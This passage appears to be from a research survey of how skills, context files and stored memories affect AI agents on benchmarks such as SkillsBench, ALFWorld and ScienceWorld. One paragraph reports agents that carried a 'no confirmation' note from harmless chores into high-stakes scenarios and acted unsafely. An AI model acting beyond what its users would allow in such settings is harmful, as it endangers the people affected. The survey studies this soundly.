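The reviewers who built SkillsBench rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and tasks where skills made no measurable difference. They also picked good skills, which averaged 10.1 out of 12 on a quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills. The 16.6-point average gain therefore measures how much good skills help on tasks chosen partly because skills help with them. Li and colleagues call this an optimistic scenario.

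Longer prompts alone might explain part of the gain from retrieved guidance. This is a reasonable concern, because about half of the benefit of the Civilization II manual remained when its words were in random order. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) describes a test of web-development skills that includes a control text of the same length, which would help separate the effect of prompt length from the effect of the guidance itself.

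A skill can also help in ways that have little to do with knowledge. According to *FinSkillBench* (2026), which tests skills for investment management, a skill may remind the agent of a formula, give it the right names for a tool's inputs, warn it about a common error, or supply a finished script. An agent that runs a finished script may succeed without learning how to do the task.

### From expert skills to a public collection

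In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 84 SkillsBench tasks, removing the favourable conditions one at a time. They collected 34,198 public skills and ran each model in its own harness, three times per task. The table shows pass rates, starting with the easiest condition.

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
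|---|---|---|---|
| Expert skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Expert skills, free to choose | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Expert skills mixed with similar public ones | 43.5% | not given | 33.7% |
| A search of the public collection plus the expert skills | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| A search of the public collection alone | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

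Claude gained 20 points under the best conditions. This gain shrank by 4.2 points when Claude could choose which skills to load, and by another 7.7 when the expert skills were mixed with a few similar ones. It shrank by a further 3.4 points when Claude had to search for skills, and by 1.7 more when the expert skills were removed from the collection, which left a gain of 3 points. The largest drop came from adding the similar skills, even though every expert skill was still available.

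Kimi's largest drop came at a different step. Its score fell 5.4 points when it had to search instead of receiving the expert skills directly, and another 13.7 points when those skills were removed from the collection. The order of the steps probably affects these figures, since removing the expert skills has less effect on an agent that has already stopped opening them.

Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models, because Kimi and Qwen ended below their baselines. The differences are 2.0 and 0.8 points, each less than two tasks out of 84. Public skills didn't help these models, but the differences are too small to establish that the skills did harm. Claude's remaining gain is also small, at about two and a half tasks.

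### Better searches and rewritten skills

Liu and colleagues measured search quality by recall, the share of a task's expert skills that appeared among the top results. A single similarity search with the task description found 47.0% of them in the top five. When Claude could write its own queries, inspect the results and search again, it found 63.1% with the same kind of similarity search. Matching by keywords alone found only 26.6%, even with repeated queries. The best method, which combined both kinds of search and included the full text of each skill, found 65.5%.

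The researchers then added a step to adapt the retrieved skills:

1. The agent reads the task and the retrieved skills.
2. It attempts the task, noting which advice works and which doesn't. It can't see the test that will score the final result.
3. It writes new skills for this task, combining the useful parts of the old ones with what it has just learned.
4. It uses the new skills in the scored attempt.

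When the collection included the expert skills, rewriting the skills raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2%, close to the 51.2% it achieved when given the expert skills directly. When the collection left them out, Claude scored 37.9% after the rewriting, slightly less than before. Kimi's score fell from 33.5% to 26.7% even with the expert skills in the collection, so a model that misjudges its own attempt can make its skills worse.

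Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a more natural test because nobody wrote skills for its 89 tasks. Claude scored 57.7% with no skills, 61.4% with retrieved skills and 65.5% with rewritten ones, a total gain of about seven tasks. Kimi improved from 46.6% to 56.2% and Qwen from 44.7% to 49.1%, although retrieval without rewriting did not improve Qwen's score.

Part of this gain may come from the practice attempt, since an agent that has already tried a task knows more about its environment even without skills, as in the explore-then-act method. The comparison doesn't include an agent that practised and took notes without retrieved skills, so the contribution of the public collection alone is the 3.7 points gained before rewriting. Even that figure is uncertain, because retrieved skills made almost no difference to the same model in the SkillRet study.

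### Do the expert skills give away the answers?

Li and colleagues required every skill to apply to a whole class of problems, and automatic checks rejected skills that contained a task's file names, its expected outputs or commands from its solution. Liu and colleagues argue that the skills still come close to spelling out the solutions. In their example, the agent must find the days on which rivers flooded at certain measuring stations. One skill explains how to download the water levels, another gives the exact address of the flood thresholds, and a third contains code for counting flood days, so an agent that follows all three has almost finished the task.

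The SkillsBench paper partly supports this objection. Li and colleagues studied the ten tasks with the largest gains and found that useful skills often specified the exact file format or mathematical property that the checking program tests. Knowing the format is legitimate expertise if everyone in the field uses it, but much less so if only the benchmark requires it.

The poor results with public skills don't settle whether the expert skills give away the solution, because a good guide to river data would be hard to replace even if it gave nothing away. A better test would be to give the three flood skills to an agent with a different question about the same rivers, such as which station had the longest drought. The download instructions should still help, but the code for counting flood days probably wouldn't. I expect many of the expert skills to contain a similar mix of reusable guidance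 and task-specific solutions.

### Is finding skills the main problem, or using them?

The two teams also disagree about where agents fail. Li and colleagues say finding skills is usually not the bottleneck, since agents generally opened at least one of the skills supplied for the task. Liu and colleagues say agents struggle to select skills, since Claude loaded all the expert skills in only 49% of its runs, and in 31% when similar skills were added.

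These findings are compatible because one team counted runs that opened any expert skill, while the other counted runs that opened all of them. The SkillsBench folder also contains only suitable skills, so even opening one at random is a good choice.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that using skills well is the larger problem when an agent has a small set of good ones, and that finding them also becomes a serious problem in a large collection. Ordering the agent to load every expert skill raised Claude's score by 4.2 points and Qwen's by 9.6, but it didn't help Kimi, which already opened skills in 86% of its runs. Claude still failed 44.6% of the time with all the expert skills loaded.

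Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, propose measuring the gain from skills that a person has selected separately from the gain from skills that the agent has to pick from an installed library. Dividing the second gain by the first gives the share of the benefit that remains when the agent has to find the skills itself. If we apply this ratio roughly to Liu and colleagues' results with the expert skills still in the collection, Kimi kept 68% of its gain, Qwen 56%, and Claude, the strongest model, 30%.

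### Guidance that is always loaded

A harness can load the same guidance every time instead of searching for it. More than 60,000 public software projects have a file for this, called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which describes for coding agents how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents with and without files such as AGENTS.md. On 300 tasks from well-known projects, they tested files written by the agents' own models. On 138 tasks from 12 smaller projects, they tested both model-written files and ones the developers had already written. The success rate was lower with model-written files, by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second, but neither difference was statistically significant. Average costs were 20% and 23% higher. With developers'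 files, the success rate was 2.4 points higher, which could also be chance ($p = 0.21$), and costs were up to 19% higher.

The guidance changed how the agents worked but didn't make them more likely to succeed. When a guidance file mentioned the package tool `uv`, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Agents with guidance also ran more tests and read more of the project. But they didn't reach the files that needed changing any sooner, although most of the model-written guides contained an overview meant to help with that.

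*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared three conditions in 288 runs on three projects. The agent had no guidance, the whole context file in every prompt, or a set of documents it could open when needed.

| Agent | No guidance | Always in the prompt | Opened when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 (15 tasks) | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 (17 tasks) | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

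Neither form of guidance had a detectable effect, but the study is far too small to rule one out. Khatri calculates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a true effect of 30 points, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

Khatri also looked at near misses, in which the agent's code failed only a few tests. The agents had chosen a poor design or made an error in the details, which no fact about the project would have fixed. One piece of advice did seem useful, a warning in the file for a project called opshin that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without guidance, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt and 1.67 times when it could open the documents. Its average working time fell by about a quarter, though this is based on only five tasks.

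The guidance may have failed to raise success because a coding agent can read the project itself, so a description of it adds little. Tests of skills in software projects are consistent with this. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that skills brought limited gains on the benchmark SWE-Skills-Bench, and losses where a skill conflicted with the project. Always loading the guidance is probably not the reason, since Khatri's agents did no better when they could open documents as needed, and Liu and colleagues got their best results with Claude by forcing it to load everything.

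### Sharing entries between agents and tasks

In *AGENT KB*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can use experience from other agents and other sets of tasks. Their knowledge base stores methods rather than answers. In one case, an agent had to find the distance between the first two atoms in a protein file. Without the knowledge base, it read the first two lines that looked like atoms, which belonged to water, and got the wrong distance. With the knowledge base, it skipped those lines and checked its result against the usual length of the bond between the two atoms.

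The main test was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The agent made one attempt, other agents looked up relevant entries and commented on the attempt without knowing whether it was right, and the agent then tried again. GPT-4.1 answered 101 questions correctly this way, compared with 91 in a single attempt without the knowledge base. When Tang and colleagues removed the retrieval step, it answered 95 correctly. So about six of the ten extra correct answers came from the entries, and the other four came from the rest of the procedure, such as the second attempt.

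Tang and colleagues also report a gain of 18.79 points for GPT-4.1, but that figure compares three attempts with the knowledge base to one attempt without it. With three attempts in both conditions, the gain is 5.46 points.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, retrieved knowledge-base entries raised o3-mini's score from 23.00% to 31.67% when it had at most 50 steps. With 100 steps, the gain was half as large. This would make sense if the entries mainly saved steps, because an agent with more steps can find more of the answer itself.

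These tests are "cross-domain" only in a loose sense. The entries for GAIA came from other sets of questions, and the entries for software bugs came from other programming tasks. Kim and colleagues also tested transfer only between coding benchmarks. None of these results shows that experience with web searches helps an agent fix a bug.

### Do gains shrink as models improve?

In SkillsBench, stronger models did not gain less from skills overall, although an entry should help a model less if the model already knows what it contains. Across the 18 pairs of model and harness, the correlation between the score without skills and the gain from skills is about −0.03. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained least, perhaps because it couldn't carry out the instructions. Several mid-range models gained more than 20 points, and GPT-5.5 gained between 15 and 20.

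Successive models from one company show no clear pattern either. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8.4 points, less than Opus 4.7's 11.1. MiniMax M3 gained 23.3, more than M2.7's 16.8.

*SkillForgeBench* (2026) found that how much models gain from skills depends on how tasks are scored. With partial credit, all models gained a similar amount, between 5.1% and 7.4%. When a task counted only if the agent met every requirement, stronger models gained much more, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.97 between the starting score and the gain. A weak model may follow part of a procedure correctly, which earns partial credit, and still fail the task under the stricter scoring.

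Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026), a separate set of runs updated on 19 November 2026, includes newer models. With skills, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest at 69.8%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.6%, Claude Opus 5 scored 60.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.1%. Vals AI concludes that skills "lifted strong and weak models alike", and lists gains of 17.6 to 25.4 points for ten models. Grok 4.6 gained 17.6 points from a starting score of about 38%, while Grok 4.3 gained 21.3 points from about 19%.

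The ten listed gains don't include Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or any GPT-5.6 model, so they can't show whether skills help the strongest models less. Small differences between these gains also mean little, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 21.2 points in Vals AI's runs and 13.6 in Li and colleagues' runs with the same harness.

An entry's content may matter more than the model's strength. In DiG-bench, giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the hidden rules let it win almost every game, because it could not have known those rules from training. An entry on how to organise a Python project helps a strong model much less. As models get stronger, gains from general procedures should therefore shrink faster than gains from facts about one environment.

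A test with the latest models is under way. Dong and colleagues plan to run 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, in each of four harnesses. They will compare agents given no skills, selected skills or an installed library, with memory of earlier runs on and off. The benchmark has only four tasks so far, and no results are available yet.

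## Why can an entry that worked before make an agent fail?

An entry can record a successful run, match the new task closely and still make the agent fail. But agents also fail for unrelated reasons, so, as *COUNTERMEM* (2026) points out, a failed task alone doesn't show that memory caused the failure. The most convincing studies change one thing about the entries and check whether the harm goes away. One traced the harm to an outdated command format, and another to procedures for the opposite goal.

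### An outdated command

*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* tested agents on 134 ALFWorld tasks. For each task, the harness retrieved ten full trajectories from a collection of 252 successful runs. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, solved 72.4% of the tasks without these trajectories and 20.1% with them.

The collection came from an earlier memory system, described in *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's tests, retrieved trajectories raised Qwen2.5-72B's success on ALFWorld from 41% to 70%, but in the newer study they lowered the same model's success from 87.3% to 69.4%. The stored trajectories used an older action format than the one the newer study's simulator expected. The two studies also had very different baselines, so their results are only loosely comparable.

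The difference was probably a single command. According to *StateAct* (2024), ALFWorld's December 2024 release replaced `put mug 1 in/on cabinet 2` with `move mug 1 to cabinet 2`. Both formats are still in use. *LifeMem* (2026) prompts the agent to use only "move", while *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists "put" among the available actions.

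In this case of drift, one outdated command can do this much damage because five of ALFWorld's six task types end with placing an object somewhere. An agent that copies the old run finds the mug, cools it and carries it to the cabinet. It then types the old command, reads "Nothing happens" and leaves the task unfinished.

### Was it the command or the length of the prompt?

Ten trajectories fill about 15,400 tokens, so the agent might instead have failed because the prompt was too long or contained too much irrelevant text. To separate these explanations, the researchers presented the same retrieved trajectories in different ways.

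| Retrieved text in the prompt | Average tokens | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Ten original trajectories | 15,401 | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Original trajectories, cut short | 2,004 | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Ten trajectories with the commands updated | 15,342 | 82.1% | 88.1% |
| Updated trajectories, as many as fit | about 1,500 | 70.9% | 83.6% |
| MATE (the researchers' repair method) | 1,617 | 81.3% | 93.3% |
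| Updated commands only, from the runs MATE selected | 290 | 79.1% | 91.8% |

Updating the commands changed only 19 of 877 lines, so the prompt stayed almost exactly as long and kept all its irrelevant text. Yet the smaller model's success rose by 62 points. Length and irrelevant text therefore can't explain most of the harm to that model.

Cutting the original text to 2,004 tokens, about an eighth of its length, recovered only 3 of the 52 points the smaller model had lost, but 11 of the larger model's 18. The cut also removed most of the outdated commands, since 2,004 tokens hold little more than one trajectory. The larger model may have coped better with one bad example than with ten, in which case its improvement doesn't show that length was the problem.

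Another control used fresh trajectories, collected with the current commands. With these and no repair, the smaller model solved 79.9% of the tasks, compared with 72.4% with no entries. In ScienceWorld, full trajectories that the same model had collected under current conditions raised its success from 25.5% to 38.3%. Both gains show that full trajectories are not harmful in themselves.

Like the Qwen models, gpt-5.4-mini did worse with the original trajectories, and its success rate fell from 78.4% to 59.7%. It failed 38 tasks that it had solved without them, and solved 13 that it had failed before. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, by contrast, raw trajectories helped the same model on ALFWorld. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but a result about trajectories in general means little unless the stored commands still work.

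The form of the entry also mattered. The smaller model scored 74.6% with short scripts that a model had written from the trajectories, slightly more than with no entries. It scored only 20.9% when given both a script and the full trajectories, so sound general advice didn't stop it from copying the bad command. This could also explain some of the advantage that other studies find for abstract entries, since a summary without exact commands can't pass on an outdated one.

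### How MATE repairs an entry

MATE stands for Memory Adaptation for Task-Conditioned Execution. It works between retrieval and the agent, using fixed rules and no extra calls to a language model:

1. It removes the old instructions that came with the stored run, which would otherwise compete with the current ones.
2. It pairs each action with the message before it, as the condition, and the message after it, as the effect. It drops the old agent's thoughts.
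3. It looks up each action $a$ in a table of rewrites $\mu$, and changes it only if it matches a rule exactly:

$$\hat{a} = \begin{cases} \mu(a) & \text{if the table has a rule for } a \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

4. It formats the result to suit the kind of task. Household tasks get a list of conditions, actions and effects, while planning tasks get a list of constraints to satisfy.
5. It adds an instruction about the current interface and fits as many runs as it can into a token limit, in the order of retrieval.

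The third step matters most. Without it, the smaller model's success rate fell from 81.3% to 51.5%. That is still far above the 23.1% it reached with original trajectories of similar length, so the other steps must have undone part of the harm even with the bad command still in place. This may be because the agent no longer saw the old instructions and was reminded of the current ones. If so, those steps also repaired the interface mismatch.

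The conditions and effects added no measurable benefit. A bare list of commands from the same runs did almost as well, and the small differences could easily be chance. Most of MATE's success also comes from undoing damage. Compared with having no entries, it gained 9 points with the smaller model and 6 with the larger one, and only the 6-point gain was statistically significant.

MATE's main limitation is that someone has to know which commands changed and write the table. MATE leaves unchanged any outdated command that has no rule, and any command that looks the same but now does something else. Condensing the runs can also remove too much. On TravelPlanner, which tests planning trips that satisfy many requirements at once, the larger model produced fully acceptable plans in 0.3% of cases without entries, 6.4% with MATE and 11.3% with full trajectories.

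### A procedure for the opposite goal

Updating an entry's commands doesn't help if its procedure leads to the wrong result. Zhu and colleagues describe such a case in a ScienceWorld task where the agent has to find a living thing. Hermes, an open-source agent framework with its own memory, retrieved a procedure for a task that looked similar but had the opposite goal, and followed it exactly. It scored −100 on this family of tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −80 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while an agent without memory solved the same tasks.

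The score is so low because of ScienceWorld's "focus on" command, which an agent types with the name of an object to commit to that object as its answer. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) describes this choice as irreversible, and a wrong one usually ends the task at once with a large negative score. A procedure for finding a non-living thing would be consistent with the failure described. Every command in it would run, including the last one, so the agent would get no warning before the task ended.

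Zhu and colleagues' own system, STRATA, has two defences against this. The first is a set of tags on each entry that name the application, the operation and the object. The harness adds the overlap between tags to its similarity score:

$$s = 0.40\,c_{\text{content}} + 0.25\,c_{\text{goal}} + 0.30\,J + 0.05\,\ell$$

Here $c_{\text{content}}$ and $c_{\text{goal}}$ are cosine similarities to the entry's content and to its description of when it applies, and $\ell$ measures shared words. $J$ is the number of tags the task and the entry share, divided by the number of distinct tags across both. Removing the tag term lowered STRATA's average score across its benchmarks from 72.9 to 59.8, more than removing any other component.

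However, tags alone don't always put the right entry first. Suppose the task is to cool a mug and put it in a cabinet, with the tags "cool", "mug" and "cabinet". The entries on heating a mug and cooling a tomato each share two tags with the task, out of four distinct tags in total, so $J$ is 0.5 for both. The formula counts a wrong operation and a wrong object equally, although only the wrong operation sends the agent to the microwave.

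The second defence is the contrast link. The harness links any two entries whose operations are paired on a fixed list of opposites, even if their objects differ. When the agent retrieves one of the two, the harness adds the other with a warning not to confuse them. In the mug example, retrieving the heating entry would also bring in the tomato entry, which includes a trip to the fridge. The model still has to work out from the goal which entry suits the task. In three trap tasks, the harness supplied the warning and the right entry every time, but Zhu and colleagues note that success also depended on the model following the warning.

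### How much did the warnings help?

The table shows STRATA's scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged over three repeats.

| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without memory | 84.0 | 80.6 | 34.4 |
| STRATA without contrast links | 89.5 | 78.7 | 43.8 |
| Links placed by hand | 95.4 | 89.8 | 44.9 |
| Links placed by the fixed list | 98.6 | 96.7 | 45.6 |

The links helped most in the two simulators, where opposite operations such as heating and cooling are common, and hardly at all on WebArena's websites. This supports Zhu and colleagues' explanation. If the links helped simply because they added text to the prompt, they would probably have helped on the websites too.

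The 18-point gain in ScienceWorld is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test had only 23 tasks. One task that goes from −100 to 100 raises the average by 8.7 points (200/23), so about two such tasks could account for the whole gain. The 9.1-point gain in ALFWorld is stronger evidence because it corresponds to about 12 of 134 tasks.

The list also has only two pairs of opposites, heat/cool and create/delete. Neither plainly covers living and non-living things, so the links may not prevent the failure Zhu and colleagues use to motivate them. Since a link adds a second procedure along with the warning, the results don't show which of the two helped. A test that added the second procedure without the warning would separate their effects.

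### What has to match

These cases suggest that an entry transfers only if it serves the same goal and its commands have a format that the environment accepts. Each command's preconditions must also hold when the agent runs it, and the command must have the same effect as before.

**Goal.** A search based on similar wording can find entries on the right topic but often fails to detect that an entry has the opposite goal, as with the heated mug. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls one form of this "negation blindness". "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" share a topic and nearly all their words, but mean the opposite. Instructions to find a living thing and to find a non-living thing are also worded almost identically but have opposite goals.

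The search can also miss a useful entry because of a difference that doesn't matter, such as new object names. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (Krishnan, 2025) tested how well several methods find ALFWorld runs that follow the same procedure as a new task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best embedding method scored 0.84 when the objects were familiar and 0.59 when their names were new. When a model first summarised each run without naming objects, the score fell only from 0.75 to 0.67. The test had just 18 tasks of each kind, and some of the unfamiliar ones had fewer relevant runs to find, so new names may not explain the whole drop. Krishnan also argues that common embedding models lose much of the order of steps because they average the vectors of all the words, so heating an apple and then picking it up would look almost the same as the reverse.

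Part of an entry can still apply when the entry's goal differs from the agent's. *MemCompiler* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each entry with the agent's current subgoal instead of the whole task, and repeats the comparison at every step.

**Action format.** An old run and a new one can have identical task descriptions but use different commands, so similar wording doesn't show that an entry will still work. Even a comparison of the full text would find the two nearly identical if only 19 of 877 lines had changed. An exact check against the list of accepted commands would catch the problem. That is easy in ALFWorld, which has about a dozen commands, and much harder on a real command line, where every program has its own options.

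Some differences in format are very small. In a ScienceWorld example from Zhang and colleagues, a model had to predict the result of connecting a light bulb to a switch with a yellow wire. It had retrieved several similar connections from the same kind of task, two of them successful, and predicted that this one would work too. The simulator returned an error because no known action matched the input.

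**Preconditions.** A valid command can still fail because of the agent's situation. In an ALFWorld example from the same paper, the model retrieved a run in which an agent picked up a soap bottle from a shelf. It predicted that taking a second bottle from a garbage can would also work, but the reply was "Nothing happens". The task was to put two bottles in a cart, so the agent may still have been holding the first one. Whatever the reason, the failure depended on the state of the room at that moment, which can't be inferred from how similar two commands are.

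Stronger models also overlook preconditions. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents wrote notes while doing harmless coding chores, some of them after the user had asked them to stop requesting confirmation. One note by Claude Sonnet 4.6 says in part, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". That was reasonable for the chores, but the notes left out the condition that little was at stake. In everyday-life scenarios where a mistake could do real harm, agents with such notes acted unsafely in 79% of episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and 58% with Opus 4.7, compared with at most 2% without memory. Keeping full transcripts did not solve the problem, since in one set of scenarios Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either notes or transcripts.

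A command's effect can change even when its format and preconditions stay the same, as in the ARC-AGI-3 game with mirrored controls. An agent can't detect this in advance by comparing texts unless the environment describes the change. It has to act and compare the result with the one in the entry, which requires the entry to have recorded a result. MATE's conditions and effects would be useful for this, although they didn't raise its success rate in ALFWorld.

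| What must match | Example of a mismatch | What the agent sees | Does similar wording reveal it? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The entry heats the mug, but the task is to cool it | Every command works, and the mug ends up hot | Partly; it finds the topic but often misses an opposite | Comparing the operation and the desired result |
| Action format | The entry uses "put", but the simulator expects "move" | An error, or "Nothing happens" | No | An exact check against the accepted commands |
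| Preconditions | The agent tries to cool the mug away from the fridge | An error, or "Nothing happens" | Rarely | Checking the current state |
| Effects | The same key now moves a marker the other way | An unexpected result, if the agent is paying attention | No | Trying the action and comparing results |

The checklist doesn't cover every way an entry can do harm. Kim and colleagues found cases of false validation confidence in coding, where an entry can do harm even when the goal is right and every command works as recorded.

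## What happens when the agent fills the knowledge base from its own runs?

In most of the experiments so far, the entries came from experts, from another model, or from a set of runs that stayed fixed during the test. Many harnesses instead let the agent add to its knowledge base as it works:

1. The harness retrieves a few earlier runs that resemble the new task.
2. The agent does the task with those runs in its prompt.
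3. The harness stores the new run, sometimes with a verdict on whether it succeeded.
4. On a later task, the harness may retrieve the new run, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose an early run is meant to cool a mug but puts it in the cabinet still warm, and the harness wrongly records a success. The next time the agent has to cool something, it retrieves this run and skips the fridge again. The knowledge base now has two records that agree, but the second is not independent confirmation because the agent was copying the first.

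### Do agents copy what they retrieve?

Xiong, Lin and colleagues' *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) studied this loop in three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned short driving paths, and one sorted network traffic by type of attack. The last two each gave a single answer instead of a series of actions, so the study is more about copying than exploration.

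For each task, the researchers measured how similar the task was to a retrieved one (input similarity) and how similar the two answers were (output similarity). For the hospital agent, they compared the questions by cosine similarity and the code with a plagiarism detector. For the driving agent, they compared two paths $v_1$ and $v_2$ with

$$\text{output similarity} = e^{-\lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert^2}$$

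which is 1 for identical paths and approaches 0 as they move apart. As the agents stored more runs, input and output similarity rose together. This is the pattern the researchers named experience-following.

On its own, this correlation is weak evidence of copying. Similar tasks tend to have similar correct answers, so the two measures could rise together even if the agent ignored its records. According to the paper's appendix, the driving measure compares the agent's path with the correct path, not the retrieved one, so unless the appendix is mistaken, it measures accuracy.

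Two experiments with the driving agent are more convincing. In one, the researchers kept the same retrieved records but replaced the stored paths with correct ones, and performance improved immediately. In the other, they added random errors to the agent's starting records, and performance dropped within 500 tasks. Only the stored answers had changed, so the agent must have been using them.

In the first experiment, errors also spread when the agent stored every run. The gap between its real records and the corrected ones widened over time because wrong paths led to more wrong paths, which Xiong and colleagues call error propagation. When the agent stored only accurate runs, the gap gradually closed.

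### Which runs to keep

The researchers compared several rules for adding and deleting records. In some conditions, a language model judged which runs to keep, though for the hospital agent the only test was whether the agent judged the task finished. In others, the harness kept only runs that matched the correct answer, to simulate a careful human checker. The table gives the success rate in percent, followed by a slash and the final number of records.

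| Rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting records only | 16.9 / 100 | 40.5 / 180 | 60.3 / 100 |
| Store every run | 13.0 / 2,411 | 32.5 / 2,125 | 60.0 / 1,300 |
| Store what the model approves | 31.4 / 1,881 | 37.0 / 1,161 | 60.7 / 1,083 |
| Same, and delete unhelpful records | 32.0 / 1,818 | 34.0 / 1,019 | 53.1 / 1,115 |
| Store what matches the correct answer | 38.9 / 1,012 | 50.9 / 1,178 | 63.3 / 860 |
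| Same, and delete unhelpful records | 42.7 / 784 | 51.8 / 846 | 67.7 / 755 |
| Same, and also delete unused records | 42.9 / 248 | 49.8 / 323 | 63.5 / 82 |

Storing everything was worse than never adding anything, clearly so for two of the agents. Storing only correct runs was best for all three.

The results are harder to explain when the model judges the runs. The hospital agent added 1,781 runs but solved only about 750 tasks, so at least 58% of the added runs were wrong, yet its success rate nearly doubled. The driving agent did worse than with its starting records alone, although as few as 24% of its added runs may have been wrong. Perhaps the hospital agent's 100 starting records covered so few kinds of question that almost any working code helped. The driving agent also retrieves only one record at a time, so when that record is bad, the prompt has no good record to offset it.

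A record counted as unhelpful if the harness had retrieved it at least five times and the agent had done badly, on average, on those tasks. Deleting such records helped when the verdicts came from correct answers. When they came from the model, it cost the network agent more than seven points, probably because the model's mistakes led the harness to delete good records. Deleting unused records as well cut the store by roughly three quarters or more, with little loss for the hospital and driving agents. (The paper's formula for this combined rule deletes a record only if it is both unhelpful and unused. The small final stores suggest that either was enough.)

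Some records make poor examples even though their tasks look similar to the new one. In the hospital data, the deleted records were about as similar to new questions as the surviving ones, but the agent's code resembled the deleted records much less. The researchers call this misaligned experience replay.

### Errors that return after deletion

Deleting a bad entry may not end its influence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes error propagation from what it calls error reproduction. In propagation, the agent retrieves a faulty entry and repeats the fault. In reproduction, a faulty entry influences a run, and a model later uses that run to write a new entry with the same fault.

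For example, a lesson might tell the agent to carry a mug to the sink before cooling it. The detour does no harm, so the runs succeed. A model that later reads those runs could easily conclude that the sink is part of the procedure, even if somebody has deleted the original lesson.

The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores runs and their outcomes but not lessons drawn from them. For each task, it either shows the agent some earlier runs unchanged or has a model write temporary guidance from them. The guidance can be actions to imitate, a general strategy, or mistakes to avoid. The system picks the option that has worked best on similar tasks, with a bonus for options it has rarely tried and a small penalty for those that need an extra model call. After the task, it discards any guidance and stores the new run.

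The researchers tested three open models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. Each agent completed ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, and after each round it was tested on separate tasks with its memory frozen. The table shows average success after the last round across the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
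| Runs and lessons | 49.3% |
| Runs | 53.5% |
| Runs, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |

All these kinds of memory beat having none on average, so the paper's results are less negative than its title. Llama 4 Scout scored lower on ScienceWorld with both runs and lessons than with no memory (7.2% compared with 9.4%), but that was the only such case among these designs. The more reliable finding is that adding lessons to a store of runs lowered success in seven of the nine combinations.

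The most direct test compared discarding the guidance after use with storing it for later tasks. Discarding it was better in all four cases. Llama 4 Scout solved 54.7% of ALFWorld tasks when discarding guidance and 26.7% when storing it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

This doesn't show that errors reproduce, because stored guidance also does direct harm when the agent reuses it on a task it wasn't written for. To look for error reproduction, Wang and colleagues flagged every lesson whose retrieval was associated with lower success, then traced which earlier lessons had been in the prompt during the runs that produced it. Lessons with a flagged ancestor were flagged more often in most of the six settings. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, since they lower the success of every lesson connected with them. The researchers say this evidence is only an association,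 so error reproduction remains plausible but unproven.

Two smaller tests make the case against lessons less clear. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time with no skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. Compared with no skills, that is about five more tasks solved with correct skills and one fewer with wrong ones. In WebShop, having GPT-5.5 vet each new lesson raised the lessons-only agent's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding vetted lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Neither set of results includes a measure of variation between repeats.

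In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), broad, vague lessons hurt performance more than specific ones on tasks the agent could already solve. Errors also accumulated when the only test of a lesson was whether it improved the run it came from. A lesson can easily pass that test and still be wrong in other runs, like the GemForge agent's ban on all fusions after a single failure.

### Clutter as tasks accumulate

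Even correct entries can get in each other's way as a knowledge base grows. *LifeMem* tested this by adding runs from ten environments, mostly one environment at a time, starting with ALFWorld and ending with real websites. It measured how learning later tasks changed an agent's score on earlier ones:

$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\frac{s_i^{\text{end}} - s_i^{\text{then}}}{s_i^{\text{then}}}$$

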